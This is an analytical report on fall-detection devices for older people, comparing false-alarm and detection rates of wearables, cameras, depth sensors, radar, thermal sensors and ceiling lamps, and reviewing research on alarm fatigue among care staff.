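That objection applies most strongly to the nursing-home trial, because staff reported residents they found on the floor and would have missed anyone who fell, got up unaided and told nobody.

By a rough calculation, unreported falls could account for many of the alarms counted as false. If the Boston staff recorded only 28.4% of falls, as in the study of patients with parkinsonian syndromes, their 89 recorded falls would imply a total of about 313, with 224 unreported. If the pendant caught 19% of the unreported falls, as it did of the reported ones, about 43 of its "false" alarms would have been real. The other 68 would still be false, just over half of all 128 alarms.

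This assumption is generous, because people who get up before anyone finds them have probably had lighter falls on average, and an accelerometer is more likely to miss those. For all 111 alarms to have been real, staff would have had to overlook nearly seven of every eight falls.

Lipsitz and colleagues allowed up to eight hours between an alarm and a reported fall, so some matches could have been coincidental. But there were only 128 alarms in 9,300 days, so chance would explain about one match at most if the alarms were spread evenly. The share of the pendant's alarms that were real is therefore probably between 13% and 47%.

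Under-reporting of falls does not improve the pendant's sensitivity. If there were 313 falls and it caught 19% of them, it missed about 250 instead of 72. One likely reason for the missed falls is that the pendant detected rapid changes of position, whereas some residents whom staff found on the floor may have slid down slowly.

### Watches and pendants on sale

No maker of a consumer watch or alarm pendant appears to publish a false-alarm rate measured on older wearers. Manufacturers instead give buyers settings and warnings, and KBY Technologies' *Fall detection and Emergency SOS on Apple Watch and Google Pixel Watch* (2026) collects those from Apple and Google. In support text quoted in Chapter's guide to the watch, Apple warns that physically active people are more likely to trigger fall detection, but it gives no figure.

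Pendant sellers are similarly vague. According to Taking Care's *Digital Fall Alarm FAQs*, its pendant eliminates "most false alarms" from day-to-day movement and is designed to detect "hard, unobstructed falls". SureSafe says its device may miss some falls, including heavy ones, because its software aims to limit false alarms.

Apple probably has the data to calculate a false alarm rate. According to Popular Science's *The Apple Watch learned to detect falls*, the company collected more than 250,000 days of recordings from over 2,500 people, some in assisted living or attending a movement disorder clinic. At one fall per thousand days, those recordings would contain about 250 falls.

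The missing figure matters more when detectors are used for longer. Garmin's watches used to offer fall detection only during certain outdoor activities. A September 2026 update lets Venu 4 owners leave it on all day, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Garmin is bringing crucial life-saving and health features to several smartwatches*. The watch then has to distinguish falls from everyday movements such as sitting in a chair, lying down on a bed or using a washbasin. When it detects a fall, it automatically sends chosen contacts a message with the wearer's location.

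Independent research has not established how often worn detectors raise false alarms in daily life. The 2026 review *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* found that developers had validated most worn systems on falls staged by healthy volunteers. In a rare trial with older wearers, which Palmerini and colleagues cite, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that a device detected 25% of real falls, compared with the manufacturer's figure of about 94%. *The Geriatric Acute and Post-Acute Fall Prevention Intervention (GAPcare) II* described a plan to give Apple Watches to 25 older emergency patients who had fallen, but the aim was to study whether patients could and would use the watch.

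Tests on younger people are easier to find but less useful. In *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls*, an app detected 77% of staged falls with a specificity of 99% on a set list of movements, which doesn't give a false-alarm rate for daily life. Chapter also cites a test in which an Apple Watch detected only 14 of 300 simulated falls. The participants were able-bodied young adults falling on purpose from a wheelchair, so the result is a poor guide to how the watch responds when an older person trips on a rug.

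Consumer organisations mostly test whether a device detects a fall. For AARP's *6 Best Medical Alert Systems With Fall Detection in 2026*, testers tested more than 30 devices with four kinds of staged fall. AARP also recruits people aged 50 and over to rate how the devices look and feel and how easy they are to set up and charge (*How We Research, Test and Review Medical Alert Systems*).

Consumers' Checkbook, an American consumer group, tried 11 alarm devices and reported several false fall alarms from movements as slight as setting the device on a table, according to Next Avenue's *Just How Well Do Medical Alert Devices Work?* The Australian consumer organisation Choice tested personal alarms for several years and found them so unreliable that it stopped publishing the reviews.

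The Senior List's *The 4 Best Fall Detection Devices in 2026, Tested by Caregivers* reports that its top device, the MGMini Lite, detected 80% of test falls and raised no false alarms in a week. One week without false alarms is weak evidence of a low rate, because a device that averaged three a week would still have about one such week in twenty. The result is compatible with a rate of up to about three a week, or more than 150 a year. Testers would need about 18 weeks of wear without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that a device does as well as the tuned sensor in Switzerland, at 0.17 a week.

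## How often do cameras and other room sensors raise false alarms?

Nobody has to wear or charge a room sensor, but it registers everything that moves within range, including visitors, pets and a blanket sliding off a bed. Depth sensors in a group of American apartments raised about one false alarm a month. About 99% of alarms from a ceiling-mounted system on a Canadian psychiatric ward were false.

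### How room sensors recognise a fall

The four common types measure different things, so different events set them off by mistake.

| Sensor | What the software measures | Typical causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Body shape and pose over time | Dropping onto a sofa, bending, changes of light, a second person crossing the view |
| Depth sensor | Height above the floor | Kneeling, sitting or exercising on the floor, pets, fallen blankets |
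| Thermal sensor | Position and movement of a warm region | Hot objects, a warm patch on a bed or floor, people leaving the view |
| Radar | Speed towards or away from the sensor | Sitting down heavily, bending, pets, dropped objects |

Software for a colour camera locates the person in each frame, as an outline or a set of joints, and tracks the body's shape over time. Among the methods *TaFall* reviews, one uses the angle and distance between the head and the hips, and another feeds the sequence of joint positions to a neural network. By such measures, a body that goes from upright to horizontal in about a second and stays there looks like a fall, even if the person has flopped onto a sofa. An ordinary image also doesn't record distance, so software can confuse someone lying on a low bed with someone lying on the floor beside it.

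A depth sensor measures how far away each point in the room is, which allows software to calculate how high a person is above the floor. The best-known example is Microsoft's Kinect, designed for video games. Pöhlmann, Harkness and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Kinect 3D Sensor for Healthcare Imaging*, explain how its two versions work. The first projects a pattern of infrared dots and calculates distance from how far each dot has shifted in the image. The second emits pulsing infrared light and measures how far the reflection lags behind:

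distance = (speed of light × lag) / (4π × pulse frequency)

The lag is a phase angle, so a full cycle is 2π. With 30 million pulses a second, a lag of half a cycle means the surface is 2.5 metres away.

Software then looks for a body that drops quickly and stays near the floor. This distinguishes a bed from the floor better than a flat image does, but a carer who kneels to help with a shoe is also near the floor. The measurements can also be faulty. Pöhlmann and colleagues note that shiny or semi-transparent surfaces distort the distances measured by the second version of the Kinect, and that complicated shapes can leave holes in the first version's image.

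A thermal sensor records temperature on a coarse grid, 80 by 62 points in *TaFall*. It works in the dark and doesn't capture faces, but it shows little of the furniture. *TaFall* notes that a person on a chair or bed appears "suspended" in space, which makes it hard to tell a loss of balance from a movement that furniture supports. *The Methods of Fall Detection* describes a thermal system that was 93% accurate in controlled surroundings but sensitive to room temperature and objects in view.

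Radar sends out radio waves and measures how movement changes the frequency of the reflection, which is called the Doppler effect:

frequency change = 2 × speed × radar frequency / speed of light

A body part moving towards a 60 GHz radar at 2 metres a second shifts the frequency of the reflected signal by 800 Hz. The trunk and limbs move at different speeds, which produces a pattern called a micro-Doppler signature. A fall typically appears as a burst of speed followed by stillness. Radar detects only movement towards or away from the sensor, so a fall across its view produces a weaker signal.

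Radar also has difficulty telling parts of the body apart. *TaFall* gives the resolution of a common radar as 15 degrees horizontally and 60 degrees vertically, compared with about one degree for its thermal sensor. At three metres, objects must be about 80 cm apart sideways or 3.5 metres apart vertically for the radar to separate them, compared with about 6 cm for the thermal sensor. Radar software therefore often relies on coarse signs such as a sudden burst of speed, which a dog or a falling object can also produce. *An Overview of Signal Processing Techniques for Remote Health Monitoring* cites researchers who found that a fall extends over twice as much distance from the radar as sitting down does, and used this difference to reduce false alarms.

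Microphones are a fifth option, but background noise makes them less reliable than other sensors, according to *Radar-Based Fall Detection Using Micro-Doppler Signatures*.

### Depth sensors in older people's apartments

The most extensive tests come from the University of Missouri and TigerPlace, a residence for older people. Microphones, webcams and depth sensors gave excellent results in the team's early laboratory tests. *Active Heterogeneous Sensing for Fall Detection and Fall Risk Assessment*, a progress report, describes how hard it was to repeat those results in apartments full of furniture and activity, where catching every fall still meant accepting more false alarms. Real falls were rare, so stunt actors visited monthly to stage them in the apartments.

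Stone and Skubic (2015) then tested the Kinect in 13 apartments. According to Pöhlmann and colleagues, it detected 98% of falls, some staged by a stunt man and nine real, and raised only one false alarm a month. The falls it missed were far from the sensor, were partly hidden by furniture, or began with the person lying down. The 98% figure therefore applies better to falls from standing in the middle of the room than to falls from bed or behind furniture.

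Broadley and colleagues list this test as covering 16 residents and 3,339 days, or about 110 months. If the false alarm rate applies to each apartment, there would be about 110 false alarms and nine real falls, so about one alarm in 13 would be real. The rate is low for a fall detector, but most alarms would still be false because real falls happened only about once a year per apartment.

*Testing non-wearable fall detection methods in the homes of older adults* (2016) reports that the team compared radar, a pair of webcams and a depth camera in ten apartments for two years. The team chose the depth camera and installed it in 94 more apartments.

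The share of alarms that are real depends on how often residents fall. In the group's later data, as tabulated by Broadley and colleagues, 67 residents of assisted-living apartments fell 67 times in 10,707 days, while one resident elsewhere fell 142 times in 601 days. If the sensor caught 98% of falls and raised one false alarm per resident per month, about 16% of alarms would be real in the assisted-living apartments, and about 88% would be real for the resident who fell 142 times.

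*Reducing false fall alerts in fall detection using deep learning models*, a master's thesis from Missouri, reports that false alarms persisted after the early trials, in the system deployed at TigerPlace in 2014. In 2021 the team added neural networks to check the depth videos. The thesis describes a further model that looks for a person in each frame, and the combination cut false alarms by 11%. A household with one false alarm a month would have about one fewer every nine months.

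### Months of video from real homes

Debard and colleagues recorded older people at home, in assisted living and in a nursing home. In 2016 they compared camera detection on real and staged falls, and found that a method that did well on staged falls did worse on real ones. The video models in *OmniFall* also did worse on falls outside the laboratory.

Even tests on such recordings can make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. For one dataset that Broadley and colleagues describe, Debard's team filmed seven people for more than 21,000 hours and recorded 29 falls. They excluded the two people who did not fall and tested their software only on the 24 hours before each fall, about 700 hours or 3% of the footage.

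Falls are about 30 times as common in those hours as in the full recordings. If half the alarms in the test were real, only about one in 31 would be real over all the footage, assuming the same number of false alarms per hour. An earlier test by the same team was even less like daily life, because it used only the 20 minutes up to and including each fall from the team's 14,000 hours of video.

The choice is practical because somebody has to check the footage, and 21,000 hours is almost two and a half years. But the hours before a fall may differ from other hours. A person who is ill or restless on the day of a fall may move differently, and a week without falls still includes visitors, cleaning and furniture moving.

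### On hospital wards

HELPER is a ceiling-mounted system that sends an alert to a smartphone when it detects a fall. In *Automated Fall Detection Technology in Inpatient Geriatric Psychiatry*, Coahran, Hillier and colleagues (2018) tested it in a mental health hospital for older people and compared its alarms with the hospital's records of falls. The system missed one documented fall and detected four falls that staff had not documented. Its sensitivity was 0.80, and only about 1% of its alarms were real.

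Those figures rest on very few falls. HELPER missed one fall and had a sensitivity of 0.80, so it caught four of five. Those four must be the ones that staff had not documented, so HELPER would have caught none if measured only against the hospital's records. Since about 1% of alarms were real, the four real ones also imply a total of roughly 270 to 800 alarms. Nurses received these alerts on the ward, and Coahran and colleagues later interviewed them about the system.

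Even when staff report a fall, the record can be unreliable. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* cites a long-term care study by Yang and colleagues in which incident reports and video agreed on the cause of the imbalance in only 45.5% of cases.

The Missouri group also tried the Kinect in six hospital rooms on a unit with very ill patients. In 100 weeks of data it raised about 11 false alarms a month, according to The Center for Health Design's *Automated Fall Detection with Quality in Hospital Rooms* (2015). It is unclear from that summary whether the figure is for each room or for all six. If it covers all six, the rate was nearly two a month per room, still about double the rate in the apartments. Hospital rooms have more staff, visitors and equipment moving around the bed, which may account for some of the difference.

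No patient fell during the data collection, so the false-alarm rate is the only result from real use. The researchers developed the system using 50 falls staged by stunt actors. They also built a "rewind" function that lets staff replay what was recorded before a fall to look for the cause.

### Radar outside the laboratory

Radar has been tested for years, but the published tests on real falls are short. Broadley and colleagues list one test of a single older person who fell six times in seven days, and another of one resident who fell 13 times in ten days. Neither test is long enough to establish how many false alarms a household would get over a year, and few people fall that often.

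Laboratory figures don't show how often these sensors would raise false alarms in daily use. *An Overview of Signal Processing Techniques for Remote Health Monitoring* cites a radar method with a sensitivity above 97% and a specificity above 90%. A detector with a specificity of 90% that judged one window every minute would wrongly detect a fall about 144 times a day.

Ordinary care homes in north-west England tried radar at a larger scale from July 2023, when the NHS board for Lancashire and South Cumbria introduced low-cost sensors made by Vayyar. According to *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, homes reported alerts for falls that had not happened and "significant alarm fatigue". Staff felt that the sensors created work without enough benefit, and the complaints led the board to look for a more accurate system. The evaluation gives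 no count of false alarms, so their rate can't be compared with those from other tests.

### Thermal sensing in TaFall

*TaFall* is a recent attempt to recognise a fall from a loss of balance instead of a burst of speed. Its software estimates the positions of the body's joints from the thermal image, using the blur left by fast movement as a clue to speed and direction. From the joints, a neural network estimates the distance between the person's centre of mass and the edge of the area their feet enclose on the floor. The distance is positive when the centre of mass is above that area and negative when it is outside, which means the person is losing balance. The network learned to estimate this distance from motion-capture recordings, and uses what it learned to classify the movement as a fall or not.

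In tests on falls staged by volunteers aged 20 to 39, *TaFall* caught 98.26% of falls and wrongly reported 0.65% of other activities as falls. Two simpler neural networks that the researchers tested had lower false-alarm rates, 0.23% and 0.46%, but caught only 89% and 93% of the falls.

The researchers then ran the system for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room at two care facilities. They accepted an alarm only when the software's confidence was at least 50% that a person was present and more than 95% that the person had fallen. The false-alarm rate was 0.00126%, about 500 times lower than in the laboratory. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the stricter settings would have reduced false alarms and days in a care facility include long stretches with little movement.

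That rate could mean anything from one wrong decision per room every 55 days to about 22 a day, depending on how often the detector made a decision. *TaFall* describes five kinds of false alarm, so at least five happened. Over 108 room-days (four rooms for 27 days), that is an average of at least one false alarm per room every 22 days, which rules out the lowest figure. At a rate of 0.00126%, five errors would also require about 400,000 decisions. Since 108 room-days contain only 155,520 minutes, the detector must have made decisions more than once a minute on average.

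The highest figure is probably an overestimate, because the software ignores frames in which it finds nobody. The actual rate is between one false alarm every three weeks and 22 a day, which is too wide a range to help a care home decide whether to buy the system.

The five causes are more useful to a buyer than the percentage:

- Hot objects in the room disturbed the detection, which staff could prevent by moving them.
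- Ordinary movements such as picking something up resembled a fall.
- A person moved quickly away from a hot object, and the blur merged with the object's heat, so the software overestimated the person's speed.
- A person wearing a backpack turned away from the sensor. The bag blocked the heat of the trunk, and the software mistook the lower half of the body for the whole person.
- A person got up and left the sensor's view, and the software mistook the warm patch on the bed for a body.

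The last case could recur every morning in a bedroom. The same confusion arose in a bathroom, where hot water had warmed the floor and a wall hid the person. It caused one false alarm with the confidence thresholds switched off and none with them on. The system also detected all 25 falls that the researchers staged during showering, but a system that misses about one fall in ten could still get that result by chance.

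The 27-day trial measured false alarms in care facilities but reports no real falls, so its sensitivity figure comes from falls staged by young adults. The bathroom test is the only evidence that the detector still catches falls at the stricter settings used in the rooms.

### Smart lamps in English care homes

Nobi, a Belgian company, sells a ceiling lamp with optical sensors. Software in the lamp analyses the images and alerts staff on their phones when it detects a fall. Residents can choose whether staff receive full images, stick figures or no images. The lamp can also alert staff when a high-risk resident sits up on the edge of the bed, much as a bed-exit alarm does.

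After the trouble with radar, the Lancashire and South Cumbria board installed about 800 of these lamps in homes with many ambulance call-outs, mostly in the bedrooms of residents at high risk of falling. The lamps first ran in a learning mode, recording falls without notifying staff, and then in an active mode, sending alerts. Researchers at Lancaster University analysed the results with staff from the board and the county council, using lamp data from Nobi and call-out data from the ambulance service.

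Capstick and colleagues report that staff took 11 minutes on average to reach a resident when the lamps were in learning mode and just under three minutes when they were in active mode. Recorded falls dropped from 1.85 to 1.28 per resident per month. The paper's seven key findings include neither a false-alarm rate nor an estimate of how many falls the lamps missed.

The recorded rate of 1.85 falls a month is surprisingly high, at about 22 falls per resident a year, or roughly eight times the rate in Australian aged care. Part of the difference could be because the residents were at high risk and a lamp should record falls that staff would never have noticed. But the lamp's count will also include false alarms unless somebody removes them. The 32% reduction is only reliable if false alarms were equally rare in both sets of data. If staff dismissed false alarms in the active mode and nobody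 did so in the learning mode, the count would drop even if residents fell just as often.

The lamps might also have prevented falls, since staff used the recordings to find causes, such as furniture in the way, which they then moved. But other research gives little reason to expect a large effect. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, which reviews research from hospitals and long-term care, found that only one of nine studies showed a significant reduction in falls. Capstick and colleagues' review of earlier studies also found that most devices did not reduce falls, although they did reduce long lies, ambulance calls and hospital stays.

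An earlier pilot of the lamp, in eight bedrooms of one home, reported larger benefits than the later, larger evaluation. Falls dropped by 84% in the pilot and 32% in the larger evaluation. Response times dropped from 57 minutes to under two in the pilot, and by eight minutes from a starting point of 11 in the larger evaluation, where there was much less time to save. Both rely on data from the lamps, but the larger evaluation covers many more homes.

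The evaluation's background section also repeats a claim of "100% accuracy and zero missed falls" in British pilot sites. A lamp's own records can't establish that it missed no falls, because they don't include the falls it fails to detect. Testing the claim would require reviewing continuous video or comparing the alarms with a separate, reliable record of falls. Accuracy also depends on false alarms, and the claim comes with no count of them.

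Staff reported mixed effects on their time. Some said they could make fewer night visits to certain residents, and others said they could direct visits to the people at highest risk. The lamps led to only limited reductions in one-to-one care. Most staff found the lamps easy to use, and 80% were confident using them to manage fall risk. These answers are about the whole product and don't show how many alerts were needless.

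The ambulance data provide the strongest support, since they don't come from the company and the researchers compared homes that had lamps with homes that did not. Total call-outs fell by about 1.5 per home a month, or 23%, and those that ended with a journey to hospital fell by 24%. Capstick and colleagues suggest that staff could use the images to check whether a resident had hit their head, and so avoid some unnecessary journeys. That benefit would come from letting staff see the fall, even if the lamp didn't raise fewer false alarms.

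## What is alarm fatigue, and how is it measured?

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many alarms that needed no action. Most research on it concerns hospital monitors, which track heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen and sound an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. Researchers do not agree on a definition. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined the term loosely or not at all. The review proposes a definition in which frequent or needless alarms lead to sensory overload and emotional strain, and then to delayed or inadequate responses. *A brief questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue in nurses and physicians* (Wunderlich, Amende-Wolf and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a sensory overload that can make staff less sensitive to alarms and less competent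 at handling them.

If alarm fatigue is defined by how people respond to alarms, it includes a nurse who calmly ignores a monitor she no longer trusts, but not a colleague who answers every alarm despite finding the noise exhausting. Defining it as overload would include the colleague, but perhaps not the nurse.

### Disbelief, overload and other work

People may respond less to alarms because they have learned not to believe them, because the alarms overwhelm them, or because they have decided that other work matters more.

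Learned disbelief, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, should depend on the share of alarms that are real, while overload should depend on the total number of alarms. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* cites evidence that people struggle to judge an alarm's importance when several tones are in use, as is common in hospitals. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* also treats emotional overload and distrust as separate causes. A carer who puts other work first may be neither overwhelmed nor unusually distrustful, but may have judged that it is more useful to finish giving a resident medication than to check an alarm that is probably false.

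Disbelief, overload and competing work all lead to unanswered alarms, but they call for different remedies. A more accurate detector should reduce disbelief. Extra staff would help with overload, and so would removing alarms that are correct but need no action. A quicker way to check alarms makes it easier to fit the checks in with other work.

### When is an alarm worth answering?

Signal detection theory describes how to decide from uncertain evidence whether something has happened. It separates how well the evidence distinguishes the two possibilities (written d′) from how much evidence is enough to act on (the criterion). For a detector:

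d′ = z(share of real events that raise an alarm) − z(share of non-events that raise an alarm)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used an alarm that caught 80% of real faults and also went off for 40% of good products, so its d′ was 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. Changing a detector's threshold moves the criterion but not d′, which rises only with better evidence.

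The person who hears the alarm then has a second decision to make. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *C* the cost of responding for nothing, and *L* the loss from ignoring a real alarm. Responding is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If half the alarms are real, responding is worthwhile when the harm from ignoring a real alarm exceeds the burden of a wasted trip. If one in ten is real, the harm has to be more than nine times the burden, and if one in a hundred is real, more than 99 times. Other evidence of a fall, such as a thud from the next room, also has to be stronger to justify responding as the share of real alarms falls. At one real alarm in ten, it has to be nine times as strong as at one in two.

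If a care home considers ignoring a real fall 50 times as bad as a wasted trip, alarms are worth answering as long as at least 2% of them are real. In the 50-resident home described earlier, a detector with one false alarm per resident a month is well above that threshold, because 12% of its alarms are real. The detector with 0.049 false alarms an hour is below it, at 0.4%. Wasted trips do more harm on a night shift with two staff, because they leave less help for the other residents.

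### Experiments with unreliable alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) reports experiments on how false alarms affect fear and protective behaviour. He tried to separate the two, since a person can be less frightened by a warning and still act on it. Three successive warnings over three minutes led up to a shock, and participants could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore trust in the warnings.

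Later experiments varied the share of alarms that were real. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how that share affected response time. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the warnings were real, and clearly more slowly when only 25% were.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students work on a task while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they answered was close to the share that were real, a pattern called probability matching. The rest answered every alarm or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the task changed the responses only modestly.

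Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell real alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are real and a person answers 25% at random, 62.5% of their decisions will be correct, compared with 75% if they ignored every alarm. They will also answer only a quarter of the real alarms. Probability matching looks like a compromise between wanting to get on with the task and being reluctant to ignore alarms altogether.

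Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range in four experiments with 256 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers as faulty, and participants decided whether to rework them while doing arithmetic for another task. The detector was the same for everyone, and the researchers changed only how common faults were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were real. Participants lost as many points for wrongly ignoring an alarm as for wrongly acting on one.

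In the first experiment, participants had no way of checking an alarm. By the second half, participants whose alarms were real 10% of the time answered only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were real 70% or 90% of the time answered almost all. Of the 35 people for whom half the alarms or fewer were real, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring nearly all alarms was the sensible choice, because participants couldn't check them and the penalties were equal, and it left more time for the arithmetic.

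The second experiment gave 80 new participants a way to check each alarm, which took about eight seconds. Unlike in the first experiment, nobody ignored nearly all the alarms. Most people kept checking even when 90% of alarms were false, and in that group 98% of decisions about alarms were correct. Checking took time away from the arithmetic. Where half the alarms or fewer were real, participants completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference.

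Workload did make a difference in the fourth experiment, which added a third task. Participants whose alarms were 90% false ignored most of them, even though they could still check, and three of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. When 30% of alarms were real, checking was still the most common response. A low share of real alarms was therefore enough to produce the cry-wolf effect when people could not check, but when they could, it also took a heavy workload.

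### Trust in silence

A detector can also lose people's trust by failing to sound an alarm when something is wrong. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking no action when there is no alarm "reliance". A care worker who skips a bedroom check because the fall detector hasn't gone off is relying on it.

In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and missed faults mainly reduced reliance. When participants had no way to check the signals, they almost always took no action on an "all clear" that was right at least 86% of the time, although between half and nine in ten of the alarms were false. When they could check, they were more sensitive to missed faults. As the "all clear" went from 98% to 93% correct, the share of these signals that participants checked rose from zero to about 40%, or to only about 9% when they had a third task.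 Other studies that Manzey and colleagues cite found that false alarms also reduce reliance, so the two effects may not be fully separate.

Missed events can be harmful enough to justify some extra false alarms. In an experiment with cockpit alerts, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* found that four false alarms for each missed event improved both accuracy and performance on another task. Fall detectors often have a much higher ratio. In the 50-resident home, one false alarm per resident a month adds up to 600 a year, compared with 20 missed falls, a ratio of 30 to one.

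### Counting alarms

The simplest way to measure exposure is to count alarms per patient, nurse or shift. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) gives about 820 alarms a day for each adult intensive-care patient, and cites studies in which more than 80% of alarms needed no clinical action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites 950 to 987 alarms a day, of which only 15.3% were false.

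Much of that gap can come from the definition, because an alarm can be right about the patient and still need no action. For this reason, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) avoided the words "true" and "false" in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. On a general children's ward, they found that 38.9% of alarms were correct about the patient's condition, but only 1.0% needed action. In intensive care, the figures were 75.6% and 12.9%.

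An average per bed also doesn't show how unevenly alarms are distributed among staff. In that study, ward nurses typically looked after two to four patients and intensive-care nurses one or two. The median filming session contained 75 alarms, but one child's monitor produced 1,430 in five hours.

A count of alarms doesn't show how staff respond or feel. In one intensive care unit, changes to the monitors' settings and a training session cut recorded alarms from 64,500 to 49,319, but the title of the study, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, suggests that the nurses' alarm fatigue did not improve enough. McKnight's Senior Living describes a Johns Hopkins University project in which alarms became shorter but more frequent, which is an improvement in duration but not in number.

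### Timing the response

Bonafide and colleagues measured behaviour directly by recording 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each room. During that time, 5,070 alarms sounded. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared that time with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

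| Unit | Needless alarms in previous two hours | Minutes until half were answered | Minutes until three-quarters were answered | Modelled response time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
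| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled response times rise steadily with exposure to needless alarms, but the observed times are less consistent. On the ward, the median response time was shortest in the group with the most needless alarms, and the delay appeared among the slowest responses. The highest-exposure group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms, and the difference between the two higher exposure groups was not statistically significant in either unit.

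The study was also too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, so a nurse may have come late because she distrusted the monitor or because she was busy with another child. The nurses knew they were being filmed, and four said they had responded faster because of it. The response times leave out about 44% of the potentially critical alarms because a clinician was already in the room when they sounded.

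A larger video study from the same hospital, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of recording, gives some reason to doubt that slow responses are dangerous. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, according to *These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond overall, but under one minute for the alarms that needed action. Nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They were also faster when they cared for a single patient or had responded to that child's alarms before, and slightly slower with each hour of a shift.

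The nurses seem to have used the type of alarm and what they knew about the child to pick out the important alarms. Judging by the laboratory results, they would have ignored nearly all alarms, since 99.6% needed no action. An average response time combines sensible delays with delays that endanger patients.

### Counting unanswered alarms

Researchers can also count the alarms that staff silence, answer late or ignore. Michels and colleagues list studies in which more than half of nurses disabled or silenced alarms. Silencing isn't always neglect, because a nurse at the bedside may silence the alarm on a monitor she is watching.

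Records of unanswered alarms can be ambiguous too. *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* (Balaguera, Wise and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of a bed-exit alarm that sent alerts to nurses' phones. Nurses reset 1,416 of 1,645 alerts within five minutes, and the researchers left the other 229 out of the response times. They explain that nurses had helped the patient without turning off these alerts, but they call the same alerts "unaddressed" in a note to their results. Nurses also admitted that they sometimes missed alerts when they were busy or not carrying the phone. The share of alerts that nobody answered could therefore be anything up to 14%.

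### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure alarm fatigue. Michels and colleagues counted 16 uses of questionnaires, six observational studies and two laboratory studies. The most popular questionnaire is the Nurses' Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire, which Torabizadeh and colleagues published in 2017. Nurses rate its 13 items from "never" to "always". The items include "Alarm sounds make me nervous" and a statement about switching the alarms off at the start of a shift.

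*Alarm fatigue and moral distress in ICU nurses in COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the original questionnaire was highly reliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related items and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91, and the correlation between repeated tests was 0.99. Translated versions may be less reliable. A nine-item Turkish version had an alpha of 0.768 in *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026). Wunderlich and colleagues object that Torabizadeh's team did not state the questionnaire's original language or explain the translation, and that some later versions are translations of a translation.

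Wunderlich and colleagues developed the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire at a Berlin university hospital as an alternative for both nurses and physicians. They used interviews, expert ratings and 585 completed surveys to reduce 124 items to nine. Total scores run from 0 to 36. Five items, such as "Alarms reduce my concentration and attention", form a stress scale. The other four cover how the unit copes, such as "Responsible personnel respond quickly and appropriately to alarms", and agreeing with these lowers the score.

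The stress scale had an alpha of 0.80 and the coping scale only 0.57. Total scores correlated at 0.56 with people's own estimates of their alarm fatigue, so the questionnaire gives broadly similar results to asking people directly. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire* found similar correlations of 0.45 and 0.53 in two later samples of 265 and 1,212 staff. Scores correlated only weakly with how many false alarms people thought they were exposed to. That correlation would probably be stronger if the scores mainly reflected people learning to disbelieve alarms.

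Neither questionnaire records what anyone did when an alarm sounded. A nurse who ignores alarms without being bothered by them could get a low stress score. Staff who are unhappy about alarms may also be more likely to fill in a survey. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) reports that there is still no established gold standard for measuring alarm fatigue.

### How far does this apply to fall alarms?

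Nearly all these measurements come from hospital monitors, and the experiments used students and small payments. Fall alarms are much rarer. Even at 0.049 false alarms per resident per hour, a home with 50 residents gets only about five in two hours. Bonafide and colleagues classed up to 29 alarms from a single patient in that time as low exposure. Their results therefore can't show whether fall alarms slow staff down, and fall alarms alone are unlikely to cause the same overload. They could still add to it in a building with many call bells and other alarms.

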